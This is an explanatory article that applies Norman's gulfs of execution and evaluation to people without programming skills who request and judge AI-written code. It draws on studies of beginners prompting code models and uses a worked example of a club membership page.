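# Norman's gulfs of execution and evaluation when non-programmers oversee AI-written code

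## What are the gulfs of execution and evaluation?

The gulfs of execution and evaluation are two terms from the study of how people use machines. The gulf of execution is the distance between what a person intends and what they must express for the system to do it. The gulf of evaluation is the distance between what the system shows and the person's judgement of whether the outcome met the intention. Three cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego, described both gulfs in the mid-1980s, as icons and the mouse began to replace typed commands. *Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, 1985) used the gulfs to explain why some programs feel direct and others laborious. *Cognitive Engineering* (Norman, 1986) made them central to a general account of how people use devices.

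Designers still rely on both terms. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on AI language systems, calls them foundational and applies them to anything from door handles to the newest technology. They are also relevant when people who cannot read code ask an AI system to write a program, as is now common, and then have to decide whether it is the program they wanted.

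### Two gaps between a person and a machine

Norman starts from a mismatch between a person's goals, which are framed in terms of their own needs and concerns, and a machine's controls and physical states. His example is a bath. The bather cares about how hot the water is and how fast it runs, but the plumbing offers a hot tap and a cold tap. Total flow is the sum of the two settings and temperature depends on their ratio, so a bather who wants hotter water at the same flow has to open one tap while closing the other. The difficulty of working this out is the gulf of execution. If the taps have separate spouts, the bather also has trouble telling whether the mixture is right, which is the gulf of evaluation. A single-lever mixer narrows both gulfs, because one movement of the lever changes the flow and another changes the temperature. Norman concedes that the lever hides the mechanism, so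 a first-time user may find it slightly harder to understand.

Each gulf runs one way, execution from the person's goals to the machine and evaluation from the machine back to the goals. Their widths can change separately, and can change in the middle of a task. Norman (2013), in *The Design of Everyday Things*, tells of a landlady who could not open a filing cabinet. The handle made it plain what to pull, and when the drawer stayed shut it was equally plain that pulling had failed. Then both gulfs opened up. Nothing about the cabinet suggested what else to try, and when Norman started twisting and pushing the front panel he got no sign of whether he was any closer. (In the end he hit it.)

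### The seven stages of action

Norman divides an action into seven stages: one for the goal, three for execution and three for evaluation. The 2013 book illustrates them with someone reading in an armchair at dusk.

1. Goal: the page is getting hard to see, and the reader wants more light.
2. Intention, or plan: the reader could open the curtains or move to another seat, and decides to turn on the lamp.
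3. Specifying the action: the reader works out how, for instance by reaching for the switch with the left hand.
4. Execution: the reader presses the switch.
5. Perception: the reader sees a glow.
6. Interpretation: the glow means that the lamp is on.
7. Evaluation: the reader compares the result with the goal. Is there enough light to read by?

Norman offered these stages as an approximation. He did not believe that clean, separable stages exist, and in earlier talks he had counted only four. People skip stages, repeat them and take them out of order. An operator monitoring a large plant often starts by interpreting an alarm and forms a goal only afterwards. In practised actions, people don't notice most of the stages until something goes wrong.

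A longer example from the 1986 chapter shows how execution and evaluation depend on each other. A writer dislikes the look of a draft letter. The goal of improving its appearance doesn't specify what to do, so the writer forms a narrower intention, to replace indented paragraphs with block paragraphs. On the word processor of the day, this meant changing every ".pp" in the file to ".sp". The file itself does not look like a letter, so evaluating the change requires another intention, to format the file and print it. Evaluation also has several levels, since the commands may be correct and the paragraphs may have changed as intended while the letter still looks wrong.

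Delayed feedback makes both gulfs harder to bridge. Norman's own refrigerator had two controls that affected each other, and it came with instructions to allow 24 hours for the temperature to settle. He observed that by then a person no longer remembers what they did and can hardly correct it.

### Semantic and articulatory distance

Hutchins and colleagues split each gulf into two parts. They treat everything a person does to operate a device, even setting a switch or turning a steering wheel, as an expression in a language. They treat what the device displays as an expression too. Every expression has a meaning and a form.

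Semantic distance is how far the meanings available in that language are from the terms the user thinks in. It is large if the user cannot say what they want, or can say it only in a complicated way. Articulatory distance is how far the form of an expression (its words, symbols or shapes) is from its meaning. Most words have an arbitrary form that a speaker has to learn, whereas "boom" sounds something like an explosion. Similarly, a person who moves a cursor by pushing a mouse makes roughly the movement they want to see.

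Both distances occur in both gulfs, and each of the four combinations corresponds to one stage of action:

| | Gulf of execution | Gulf of evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic distance | Forming an intention: what could I ask of this system that would meet my goal? | Evaluating: does what the output means amount to what I wanted? |
| Articulatory distance | Specifying the action: what must I type, press or move to ask for it? | Interpreting: what do these words, numbers or shapes mean? |

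The paper's example of semantic distance in evaluation is a water tank. An operator wants to control how fast the water rises, and the only gauge shows the current level. Suppose that it reads 40 centimetres and, two minutes later, 46. The operator has to remember the earlier reading, keep track of the time, subtract and divide:

(46 − 40) ÷ 2 = 3 centimetres per minute.

To learn whether turning the valve slowed the rise, the operator must take two more readings, calculate a second rate and compare it with the first. The gauge is accurate and its readings contain all the information the operator needs, but they show levels while the operator thinks in rates, and the conversion takes effort and attention. A display of the rate shortens the semantic distance because the machine does the conversion.

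Changing only the form of the display would help less. A moving graph and a table of numbers can carry the same information, so they have the same semantic distance, but the graph has a shorter articulatory distance because a climbing line looks like a rise. Similarly, a better-drawn level gauge would still show only the level.

The tank operator can work out the rate with arithmetic. Checking an AI system's work in a spreadsheet can be harder. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), a study of people doing this, four participants remarked that they could see the computed values but not the logic that had produced them. Studying the values more closely may not reveal that logic, since many different formulas can give the same value. The study counts this as a problem of the gulf of evaluation. It also uses a proposed "gulf of envisioning", the difficulty of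 forming a clear intention and foreseeing what a request will produce.

### Two ways to bridge a gulf

Norman saw only two ways to close the gap, which were to move the system closer to the user or the user closer to the system. A designer can move the system closer by supplying a mixer tap, a rate gauge, or a language that describes the task in its own terms and leaves the machine to translate the description into detailed instructions. This makes the system less general. An apple-peeler, for example, suits its purpose perfectly but does little else. If a tool of the kind Norman called intelligent in 1986 also gives no indication of what it is doing, the user "can feel like a bystander". Such a system can be much closer to the user on the execution side while remaining remote on the evaluation side.

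Users cross the gulfs by learning. This includes acquiring a conceptual model, a working idea of how the thing operates, which Norman's later book lists with feedback as the main help in evaluation. Norman used a conceptual model to open the filing cabinet. He guessed that the mechanism was out of alignment, which gave him something to try.

Practice also makes the gulfs easier to cross, but Hutchins and colleagues argue that it "does not reduce the magnitude of the gulfs". They quote an expert in vi, a text editor with terse keyboard commands, who thinks "delete that word" and finds that the fingers have already typed "dw". To this person nothing could be more direct. But the expert is remembering what a newcomer would have to work out, and by calling the editor direct, credits it with work that the user has done. Hutchins and colleagues distinguish this from users coming to think about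 the task itself in the system's terms, which does shorten the semantic distance, though some intentions may then never occur to the user.

Those two kinds of learning are hard to separate. In *Making Abstraction Concrete*, Min, Hollan and colleagues (2026) return to the vi example and depict it as a gradual alignment between the user's picture of the task and the system's. James Hollan also co-wrote the 1985 paper. After surveying 457 papers on interactive systems, the group argues that the original model neglects the transformations inside a system, and proposes a third gulf, of abstraction, for the mismatch between how the user and the system structure information. Their objection has some force for software that turns a loose request into thousands of precise instructions, but the original two gulfs can still describe the jobs left to the person, asking and judging.

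On either account, distance is a relation between a task, a person and an interface. Directness, in the words of the 1985 paper, is "never a property of the interface alone". The paper compares a piano with a violin. The piano is far more direct for someone who wants to sound a middle C, because it has one key for the note, while a violinist must put a finger on exactly the right spot and draw the bow. But the violin is more direct for a virtuoso who wants vibrato and fine shades of pitch, because a pianist can only throw hammers at strings. A direct interface also does not make up for ignorance of the task. An operator who does not know how fast a tank should fill will get little from a perfect rate gauge.

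### Code, running programs, tests and coding agents

Code is a set of instructions for a computer, written in a programming language. When the computer carries them out, the program is running. The user normally sees the result, such as a window, a web page or a column of figures, which can look very different from the code.

Zi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*, give a small example in the language Python. The program should take a list of words, spell each one backwards and then sort the list alphabetically. Given "cat" and "dog", it should return "god" and "tac". One AI-written version contains this line:

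`words = [word[::-1] for word in words]`

Someone who knows Python reads the line as "spell every word backwards". The symbols `[::-1]` don't suggest "backwards", so the articulatory distance is long for everyone else. This version also has a fault, a property of the code that makes the program depart from what the user intended. It reverses the words, sorts them, and then reverses them again, so "cat" and "dog" come back as "dog" and "cat". A reader who understands each line still has to work out what the lines do together and compare that with the goal, which is the semantic part of the work.

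A test pairs an input with the output the program should give, and a computer can run the program on that input and compare the two outputs. The pair above would expose the fault. A test with "mum" and "dad" would not, because both words read the same in either direction, so the correct and faulty versions both return "dad" and "mum". Passing a test shows that the program behaves as expected on that input.

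A coding agent is an AI system that writes, runs and changes code over many steps with little human input. *The End of Code Review* (2026) describes it as a large language model, the kind of AI that produces text and code, working in a loop where it can read and write files, run commands and tests, and try again until it reaches the goal or a stopping condition. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are well-known examples. Many other AI agents can use only the tools a developer has defined in advance, but *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) points out that a coding agent writes and debugs its own scripts as it works. The user makes a request in ordinary language and may never open the files. Vibe coding means making software this way, judging it mainly by running it, and responding to problems with another request.

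### Non-programmers, beginners and professionals

Researchers usually sort users by background. *From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 162 people who practise vibe coding and classed them as non-developers if they reported no formal programming training or professional experience. Novices had done tutorials, coursework or small personal projects, and professionals had written, maintained or reviewed code as part of a job, research or formal development work. Other studies define beginners more narrowly. The participants in *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (2024) were students who had completed a single programming course.

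The gulf of evaluation depends on how well a person can read code, which their background indicates only roughly. Here, a non-programmer is someone who can run a program but cannot read or edit its code. A beginner, who has taken a first course or built a few small projects, reads code slowly and in part. A professional can normally follow what the code does and change it. Some people without any training have learned enough to work out what a short script does, so the survey's non-developers probably include a few beginners.

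Of the three, the professional has a good chance of noticing the second reversal in the faulty word program's code, while the beginner may get stuck at `[::-1]`. The non-programmer has only the output list and has to know what list to expect. Min and colleagues make the general point that code may look abstract to a novice, yet it is exact, and a proficient programmer can handle it intuitively. Programmers don't always have the advantage, though. An accountant who cannot read code may know far better than the professional what the totals in a set of books should be, and if the program displays its results as totals, the accountant has a smaller gulf of evaluation.

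## What happens to each gulf when an AI writes the code?

A club secretary wants a web page that lists the members and shows in red anyone who owes a subscription. Each subscription lasts twelve months from the day the member pays. A secretary who can program might write the page by hand, while one who cannot read code might ask a coding agent for it. Both go through Norman's seven stages, but they do different things at most of them.

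| Stage | Writing the page by hand | Asking an AI for it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Know who owes a subscription | The same |
| Intention | Build a page that compares each member's last payment with today's date | Have the AI build a page that shows who owes |
| Specifying the action | Work out how to store the dates, which commands compare them and how to colour a row | Choose the words of the request |
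| Execution | Type the code and run it | Send the request |
| Perception | See the page or an error message, with the code alongside | See the page, and perhaps some files of code |
| Interpretation | Work out what the red rows, the error message or a line of code means | Work out what the red rows mean |
| Evaluation | Are the right people in red, and is the rule in the code the right one? | Are the right people in red? |

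The AI takes over most of the work of specifying and executing. The programmer also does more evaluation than the table shows, because nobody writes such a page in one pass. The programmer stores one date and prints it back, then compares two dates, then colours a single row, checking the result each time. By the time the page is finished, the programmer has judged most of its parts. A coding agent goes through similar steps without the secretary, who is left with one large evaluation at the end.

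Writing by hand also forces decisions. The programmer has to settle whether a subscription runs out after twelve months or at the end of the calendar year, because the two rules need different code. "Show who owes a subscription" leaves the question open, and the AI may answer it either way. Suppose that its code contains this line of Python:

`paid_up = last_payment.year == today.year`

The line counts a member as paid up if their last payment fell in the current calendar year, so almost every row will turn red on 1 January. But the page will look right if the secretary tries it on 5 December. Everyone who has paid since January is still within their twelve months, and nearly everyone who last paid in an earlier year does owe money. The page will be wrong only about members who last paid after 5 December the year before, and the club may not have any.

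So the secretary gets two outputs, the code and the running program. The code contains the rule for every date, while the page shows only the rule's result for today's list. Someone who reads Python could spot the fault on the day the page arrives, but the secretary has to wait for January or think of trying a January date.

### Two meanings of "widens"

Whether AI has widened the secretary's gulf of evaluation depends on whether we compare the same non-programmer before and after AI, or compare two users of the same AI, only one of whom reads code.

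Before AI, a secretary who could not program kept a list on paper or in a spreadsheet, bought ready-made software, or persuaded a member to write a program. The gulf of execution was so wide that people in this position seldom had a program of their own to judge. AI has narrowed that gulf enough that they can now get one, and they then face the gulf of evaluation. They had little reason to cross this second gulf before, so AI has exposed them to it rather than widened it.

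A study from before AI coding tools shows how much stood in the way. Ko, Myers and Aung (2004), in *Six Learning Barriers in End-User Programming Systems*, looked at beginners learning Visual Basic.NET, a language with tools for building windows and forms. Earlier research had concentrated on the language itself, and they wanted to include the surrounding tools and libraries of ready-made code. As Ko later explained in *Barriers to Successful End-User Programming*, more than thirty students could consult teaching assistants about any problem that they felt unable to overcome. The assistants wrote down the problem and what the student had already tried. Six kinds of barrier accounted for all the cases. On the membership page they might look like this:

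- Design: working out the steps of a solution, such as how to sort members by how long they have owed money.
- Selection: finding a command that does the job, such as one that gives today's date.
- Use: learning how to operate that command, for instance what form of date it needs.
- Coordination: getting parts of the program to communicate, so that a payment entered on a form reaches the list.
- Understanding: forming a guess about why the program behaves as it does, when a paid-up member appears in red.
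- Information: gathering the facts to test that guess, such as the payment date that the program has stored.

The design, selection, use and coordination barriers belong to the gulf of execution, since they stop a person from expressing what they want. The understanding and information barriers begin in the gulf of evaluation, but they involve diagnosing problems as well as judging results. In lecture slides for the University of Washington, Ko traces every barrier either to the difficulty of solving the problem or to poorly usable programming interfaces for expressing the solution. An AI that writes the code removes most of the second source, because the user never works with those interfaces. It also does much of the problem solving.

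The study could hardly have recorded the remaining difficulty, because the assistants' notes began when a student felt stuck. A student who didn't realize their program was wrong had no reason to ask for help, and the secretary in December is in the same position.

Ko had also watched non-programmers use Alice, a tool for making interactive 3D worlds. When something went wrong, they had to guess the cause from the program's visible output. Ko and Myers then built the Whyline, which let users pick a behaviour and ask why it had or had not happened. They found that it cut debugging time by a factor of eight. This is strong evidence that better feedback can make diagnosis much easier, at least in Alice, but users still have to notice a problem before they can ask about it.

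The other comparison keeps the AI the same and varies the person. Someone who can't read code can type the same first request as someone who can, so that request need not be harder to make. When the AI has finished, the person who can read code can examine both the code and the running page, while the other person can examine only the page. In this sense, the gulf of evaluation is wider for the person who can't read code, unless the page shows everything that matters.

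The change is different for professional programmers, who used to know their code because they had written it. With AI, they have to read code they didn't write. Studies of their difficulties are useful, but a professional who finds checking code harder than before may still find it far easier than the secretary does.

### How much work the AI completes

An AI can now do a lot of work between the request and the result. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures how much with a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model completes in half its attempts. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the horizon doubled about every four months on METR's original set of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026)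 reports that models are still improving quickly at work relevant to AI research, and that their abilities are becoming harder to measure. This update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and the membership page is a small job compared with them.

When an AI succeeds at only 50% of tasks at the limit of its time horizon, someone has to find out which half of the attempts failed. METR can do this because its tasks have checkable answers. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's guide to the measure, also describes the tasks as self-contained and well specified, whereas most real work draws on earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge. METR therefore has a precise request and a reliable way to check the result. The secretary has neither, so we can learn a good deal from a long time horizon about the work between the two gulfs, but very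 little about the gulfs themselves.

Models also do less well where success is hard to define. Newsroom America also reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of the results useful. Checking a membership page is far easier, but the finding is a reason to be careful about assuming that an AI that builds well will judge equally well.

### Norman's argument about automation

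Norman considered a similar arrangement in aircraft, where the machine does most of the work and a person oversees it. In *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989), written for a Royal Society meeting and published in 1990, he blamed poor feedback rather than too much automation. This replaced his earlier diagnosis from 1986, when he had warned that "overautomation" could turn users into passive observers.

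In one of his cases, a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power in an outer engine in 1985. The autopilot corrected for the uneven thrust until it reached its limit. By then the crew had no time to find the cause, and the plane dived 31,500 feet before they recovered it. On another flight, fuel was leaking from one side, and the autopilot compensated for the imbalance by turning the control wheel in plain view of the pilots. Neither of them noticed until the flight engineer remarked on an odd fuel reading. Norman took part in an informal re-run of the leak in a simulator, and the engineer in the simulator missed the turned wheel too, although he had read the accident report.

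The secretary's code is like that wheel. It sits in a folder, complete and accurate, but the secretary learns nothing from it. Unlike a pilot who looks at the wheel, the secretary wouldn't know what the code means even after opening it.

Norman then imagines the captain handing control to the first officer instead of the autopilot. The captain is just as far removed from the flying, but a first officer would probably mention having to correct more and more, and wonder aloud why. Norman supports this with a 1979 crash in which automation played no part. A commuter plane hit the ground near Cape Cod after its captain became incapacitated, possibly by a heart attack. The first officer did not realise, because this captain hardly ever answered anyway.

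A club member who wrote the page as a favour would have been in the first officer's position. The secretary couldn't have read that person's code either, but the member might well have asked, "Do subscriptions run out at the end of the year?" A coding agent can ask the same question or mention the rule it has used, but it can also finish the job without doing either. Norman explains designers' failure to include feedback in the same way. The equipment works without it, so they regard the task as complete. He didn't think adding alarms would solve the problem, because they irritate people and go off too often. He wanted feedback closer to ordinary conversation in a cockpit, but admitted that nobody yet knew how to build it.

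Language models have changed that part of the problem, since a coding agent can give a running commentary in plain English. But the commentary has to be about things the listener understands. "I treat anyone who has paid this calendar year as up to date" would alert the secretary, while "I normalised the date field" would not. Norman's pilots could also fly the plane once alerted, whereas the secretary can only make another request, so feedback helps with noticing a fault but doesn't solve the problem of correcting it.

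In a later essay on self-driving cars, Norman described the paper as arguing that automation is most dangerous when it is nearly complete, because supervisors become complacent. If this carries over to software, longer time horizons could make people worse at overseeing the failures that remain. But this is an inference from cockpits and cars, and a secretary who receives a new page and must answer to the members for it may be more alert than a driver after a hundred uneventful hours.

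### Do language models need new gulfs?

Several groups have concluded that Norman's two gulfs are no longer enough. In *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning*, Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2023) argue that stating an intention to a language model is itself the action, which narrows the gulf of execution because the user no longer has to specify and perform the steps. They argue that the gulf of evaluation may grow, because the same request can produce different results. They put much of the remaining difficulty in a "gulf of envisioning", which they divide into a capability gap (setting a task in a way that the model can accomplish), an instruction gap (wording the request) and an intentionality gap (knowing what to expect of the output). In their main example, a retirement toast, "Write a toast for Taylor" is easy to type, but a good result depends on details the user must think of before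 asking, such as the length, the humour and Taylor's fondness for golf.

The capability and instruction gaps seem to be new names for parts of the gulf of execution, where Hutchins and colleagues had already placed the questions of what to ask of a system and how to express it. Subramonyam and colleagues still have a reason to return to these questions. Designers of conventional software worked out what people were likely to want and provided a button or menu for it, so researchers could more or less take the user's intention for granted. An empty text box doesn't give users that guidance. Some designers have tried to restore it, for instance with visual environments for building a series of prompts. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* counts these environments among the attempts to narrow the new gulf.

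The intentionality gap also makes evaluation harder, because a person who goes straight from a goal to a finished result skips the planning that would have given them a standard to judge it by. Subramonyam and colleagues distinguish this problem from the gulf of evaluation, which they attribute to unclear feedback and which a better display can narrow. A secretary who has never considered what should happen to a member who pays half the fee cannot tell whether the page handles that case correctly, however clear the page is. Norman's account can accommodate this, since people in it compare the outcome with their intentions, and a vague intention is hard to compare against. He did not make much of the connection, but it matters here because a person who hasn't worked out what they want when they ask for the code will later have trouble judging the result.

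It affects people who read code as well as those who don't, but reading the code gives a second chance to catch the problem. A programmer who sees `year` in the code may notice a question about the calendar that nobody had asked.

The paper argues from theories of thinking, using writing as its main example, and not all of its argument applies to software. A model may write a different page each time the secretary asks, but a finished page will normally give the same result for the same list and date. The page is hard to evaluate more because it follows a rule the secretary can't see than because of chance.

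*Interactive AI Alignment* (Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2023) starts from a similar observation, that users now describe an outcome instead of invoking operations. It divides alignment, meaning agreement between the user and the AI, into three kinds. If a user asks for a TODO app, the AI could seek specification alignment by replying with a short description of the app it will make. Process alignment concerns how it will make the app, such as which libraries it will use. Evaluation alignment is help with checking and understanding the result, for instance by running the app in a safe environment or adding comments to the code. *SPEAR* (2026), a position paper on AI agents, keeps all three and treats alignment as something that people and agents have to maintain and repair over time.

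Each alignment has a matching gulf. Terry and colleagues relate the specification gulf to Norman's gulf of execution and what they call the validation gulf to his gulf of evaluation. The process gulf spans both, because a user may want to control how the AI works and inspect the work afterwards. It is a separate concern for a professional who cares which libraries the code uses, but for a non-programmer it is mostly covered by the other two. The secretary has no opinion about databases but does care that strangers can't see members' addresses, which is a requirement to state at the start and check at the end.

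Terry and colleagues draw a distinction within evaluation that is more useful for the secretary, between verifying that an output meets the goal and understanding the output. The secretary could verify the red rows against the treasurer's records without understanding any code, although the calendar-year fault shows that this check can miss faults. Terry and colleagues also suggest that none of their gulfs may be fully bridgeable for sufficiently advanced AI, and point out that no general procedure can establish whether arbitrary code is correct. But the secretary only needs assurance that one page handles the cases that will arise in one club.

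A third proposal keeps both gulfs and adds detail within them. *CoLadder* (Yen, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) adapts Norman's stages for programmers who use AI, and divides the gulf of execution into forming intentions and "externalising" them, or putting them into a request. An abstraction gap separates the intention from the code. In the paper's example, a programmer asks the AI to "validate email when form submitted", meaning as soon as the user clicks the button. The AI writes code that checks the address later, when the page calls another part of the system. The request matched the programmer's intention but did not specify exactly when the check should run.

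Their tool, also called CoLadder, lets a programmer break a goal into a tree of smaller requests, each linked to the code it produces. Yen and colleagues based it on interviews with six programmers, all of whom already divided up their tasks in a similar way. One said that clear intentions were important for verifying the generated code. In a test with twelve more programmers, the tool helped them express their intentions and evaluate and change the code. These small studies give some practical support to the connection between asking and judging. But all the participants were experienced programmers, and in the adapted stages evaluation means comparing the generated code with the intention. A secretary could write the same tree of requests but would have to judge each branch by what the page does.

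## How well can people who do not program say what they want?

To study how well people ask for a program, researchers have to take over the job of judging whether it works. Otherwise, a user who wrongly accepts a faulty program moves on, and nobody learns whether they could have asked for a better one. In the experiment behind *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other*, Nguyen and colleagues had a computer test every program, so participants always knew whether the code had passed and could concentrate on asking for it.

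### Asking when a computer does the judging

The 120 participants were students at three US institutions who had completed only one programming course. The 48 problems came from those courses, so the students had already learned to write similar programs by hand. Each student attempted eight problems.

For each problem, a web page showed students the program's name, the names of its inputs and a few examples. The researchers left out a description in words because students in earlier studies had often copied such descriptions straight into their requests. In one problem, the list 2, 2, 2 and the number 3 had to give 8, 8, 8. The student had to work out that the program raises every number in the list to a given power, and then say so in English. Codex, an OpenAI model, wrote the code, and the page ran it on the examples and highlighted any that failed. Students could see the code but not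 edit it. They could reword the request and try again as often as they liked, although half the problems had a five-minute limit.

That problem was one of the easier ones, and 85% of the students who tried it succeeded. Overall, only 24% of attempts produced working code, but students eventually solved 57% of their problems. One student needed 32 attempts at a single problem, and another gave up after 26. Students who met a problem last did no better at it than students who met it first, so practice within the session did not help.

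These students struggled even though a computer checked every result, which is help the club secretary won't have. Their difficulty therefore can't have come from failing to notice that a program was wrong. But the experiment also made asking for a program harder in one way, because students had to infer someone else's goal from examples, while the secretary starts with their own.

Some of the trouble came from Codex. About one request in twenty produced code that could not run because it had Python syntax errors. Codex could also return a different program when a student repeated a request, or the same wrong program after a student changed it. Getting the same wrong program again happened to 72 of the 120 students and accounted for 70 of the 340 problems that students abandoned. Such a system is hard to learn from because a sensible change to a request may have no visible effect. Many students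 wrongly decided that Codex was looking up keywords, and some responded by adding more programming terms.

Feldman and Anderson (2024), in *Non-Expert Programmers in the Generative AI Future*, repeated the experiment with 67 students who had no programming experience. They kept Codex and the automatic tests but gave each student only four problems, from the simpler categories. These students solved an average of 1.4, while the beginners had solved 2.6 of the first four they tried. The non-programmers made 3.5 requests per problem and the beginners 2.75, so the non-programmers were not giving up sooner. One non-programmer submitted 90 requests and solved two problems.

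Both groups had the same automatic judge, so the difference must lie in how they wrote or corrected their requests. About a quarter of the beginners said they looked at the generated code first when deciding what to change. The non-programmers rarely mentioned the code, and those who did understood little of it. This fits the idea that being unable to read code makes it harder to correct a request. However, a programming course also gives people practice in describing programs, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

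### Leaving out a requirement

A request can fall short of what the user wants in three ways. The user may leave out a requirement they know about, word one badly, or not know that one exists. Participants in these experiments tended to blame the wording. In Feldman and Anderson's study, 42% of the non-programmers mentioned the wording, and one complained that a tool that depends on knowing the keywords is "pretty inaccessible".

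Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Substance Beats Style*, checked whether wording was really to blame, using 1,749 requests that 80 of the beginners had written. One of the problems was to work out a grocery bill with sales tax. A student explained how to multiply each price by its quantity, add up the results and apply the tax. The code failed. For a basket costing 14.43 and a tax rate of 7%, those instructions give:

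14.43 × 1.07 = 15.4401

The expected answer was 15.44. The student added a sentence about rounding to two decimal places, and the next program passed. The answers to the other two examples on the page, 14.43 and 10.5, needed no rounding, so only the first example showed the student that something was missing.

Experienced programming teachers listed such facts for each problem and marked which ones each request contained. Students' final requests succeeded 86% of the time when they included every fact on the list and 40% of the time when they lacked at least one. The 40% overstates how well incomplete requests work, because some of the successful ones only listed the answers to the examples and would have failed on any other input. However, the teachers compiled their lists partly by looking at what successful requests contained, so some of the link between including every fact and succeeding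 is built in.

Some students fell into loops, editing a request and getting a wrong result they had already seen. They went on to solve the problem 30% of the time, compared with 72% for everyone else. In these loops, three-quarters of the edits only reworded facts already in the request or adjusted their detail. Most students who escaped did so by adding a fact or describing one more fully.

The students knew that the code was wrong, and the examples on the screen contained the information they needed to fix it, but they often changed the wrong thing. A failed test shows that the output differs from what the user wanted, but not which sentence is missing from the request. The students also had to guess how much the model would fill in without being told. A shop assistant rounds a bill to the nearest cent without being asked, and it is easy to expect a model to do the same.

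### Wording it badly

To test the effect of wording alone, Lucchetti and colleagues took the students' requests and swapped one term at a time, such as "whole numbers" for "integers". They gave the original and altered versions to two sizes of Meta's 2024 model, Llama 3.1, and had it write 200 programs from each. Replacing loose terms with standard ones did not reliably improve the programs, but replacing a standard term with a loose one sometimes made them worse, most clearly when the loose word had its own technical meaning. For example, "set" is a poor substitute for "list" because a set is a different way of storing data in Python, as is "print" for "return" because printing shows a result on the screen without passing it back to the rest of the program.

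The articulatory distance, in Hutchins and colleagues' terms, was fairly short. Students could use their own words for most things, unless those words already meant something else to a programmer.

Plain language sometimes worked better than technical language. One problem was to count the "&" symbols in a list of short strings of characters. When Feldman and Anderson reran the requests on another model, the non-programmers' requests worked 94% of the time and the beginners' 58%. Most of the non-programmers just asked for a count of the symbols, while the beginners often made mistakes in describing how the data was stored.

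In another problem, the program had to add up the numbers at the end of each line of a small table. Eleven non-programmers made 63 requests, and none worked. Feldman and Anderson judged that 29 of the requests described the task adequately, including "add values at the end of each line and output the sum". Most people would understand that request, so the fault lies in Codex rather than in the user's wording.

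Wording a request also means choosing how much detail to give, and at what level. Liu, Sarkar and colleagues (2023), in *What It Wants Me To Say*, call this problem "abstraction matching" and treat it as part of Norman's gulf of execution. The user knows what they want but has to find a phrasing that the system will turn into the right action. General advice and stock examples help only a little, because they aren't about the user's own task. Liu and colleagues instead built a spreadsheet tool that uses "grounded abstraction matching", which restates each request in a form the system can follow. In their example, a journalist has a table of astronauts that lists each one's total hours in space and missions.

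1. The journalist types "calculate average mission length".
2. Codex writes some Python code. The tool runs it without showing it, and a new column of figures appears. Some of its cells are empty.
3. A separate part of the tool analyses the code and translates it into English steps by fixed rules. The steps are to create a column called "Mission Length" and to divide the hours in space by the number of times "STS" appears in the list of missions.
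4. The journalist sees the mistake. "STS" appears only in the names of Space Shuttle missions, so the code has missed all the others. The journalist edits the step to count the commas in the list and add one.
5. The tool sends the edited steps to Codex as a new request, runs the new code, and displays the new figures and steps.

The empty cells belong to astronauts who never flew on the Shuttle. The figures that did appear can also be wrong. Joseph Acaba spent 3,307 hours in space on two missions, one of them on the Shuttle, so the correct average is 1,653.5 hours. The faulty code divides by one and gives 3,307. That figure looks plausible, but the English step shows why it is wrong.

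The restated steps therefore help with evaluation, although Liu and colleagues designed them mainly to teach people how to ask. Unlike an ordinary explanation, the steps are something the user can edit and send back as a request. When the researchers sent unedited steps back to Codex, the new code gave the same output as the original code about 85% of the time.

They tried the tool on 24 people, none of whom saw any code. Half used the version described above, which restates the steps. The other half used a version that gave general guidance, such as breaking the task into steps and stating what kind of result to expect. Everyone completed all three tasks. The first group took about 33 minutes on average and the second about 28, and both needed roughly the same number of requests. Neither difference was statistically significant.

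The restated steps did change how people recovered from a wrong answer. One task asked how many Super Bowls, the championship games of American football, New Orleans had won. Codex sometimes counted the games played in the city instead. A participant who saw "Host City" in the restated steps knew at once to point the system to the "Winner" column. People with the restated steps were better at recognising a partly correct answer. They moved on to the next part of the task 19 times, compared with 7 times in the other group, which more often discarded such answers. Seven of the twelve said or showed that they had picked up phrasing from the steps.

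These findings about correction are useful, but only three of the 24 participants had little or no programming experience, and fourteen called themselves moderately or highly experienced. The secretary might find it harder than these participants did to think of counting commas and adding one.

### What a newer model changed

Codex is now obsolete, and so are some of the failures it caused. In these experiments, it also handled each request without the context of earlier ones, whereas a user today can say "now round the total" and the model will identify the right total from the conversation. Lucchetti and colleagues found that the students' requests were still challenging for Llama 3.1, but that model is also more than two years old. Current models complete far longer tasks than summing a column.

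Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su (2026), in *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*, came closer to present practice. They had 100 university students in Zurich build small web applications with Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from May 2025. The students talked to the model in a chat window, tried the application beside it and asked for changes, but never saw the code. They had three tasks: copy an existing application, add a feature to another, and copy one whose labels gave no hint of its purpose. One application planned a weekend's meals within a budget and nutritional limits.

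As in the earlier experiments, the researchers gave students a finished version of each application to explore instead of a written description they could copy. A notice showed students how many of the features they had tried. A grader who did not know whose work it was then scored how well each feature worked, and the average score was 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1. This does not mean that more than half of the features failed, because the top score required every feature to exceed expectations. Several students also ran out of time when they were close to a solution. But the task was clearly still not trivial with the newer model, even for students who had all taken a computer science course.

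The students also took tests of computer science and reasoning, and wrote an essay explaining a technical idea to a non-expert. Application scores had a correlation of 0.39 with computer science scores and 0.29 with essay grades, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Together, computer science scores and essay grades accounted for about a fifth of the differences in students' application scores. After the researchers allowed for reasoning ability, the correlation fell to 0.28 for computer science and to 0.19 for writing, and a correlation of 0.19 could be due to chance.

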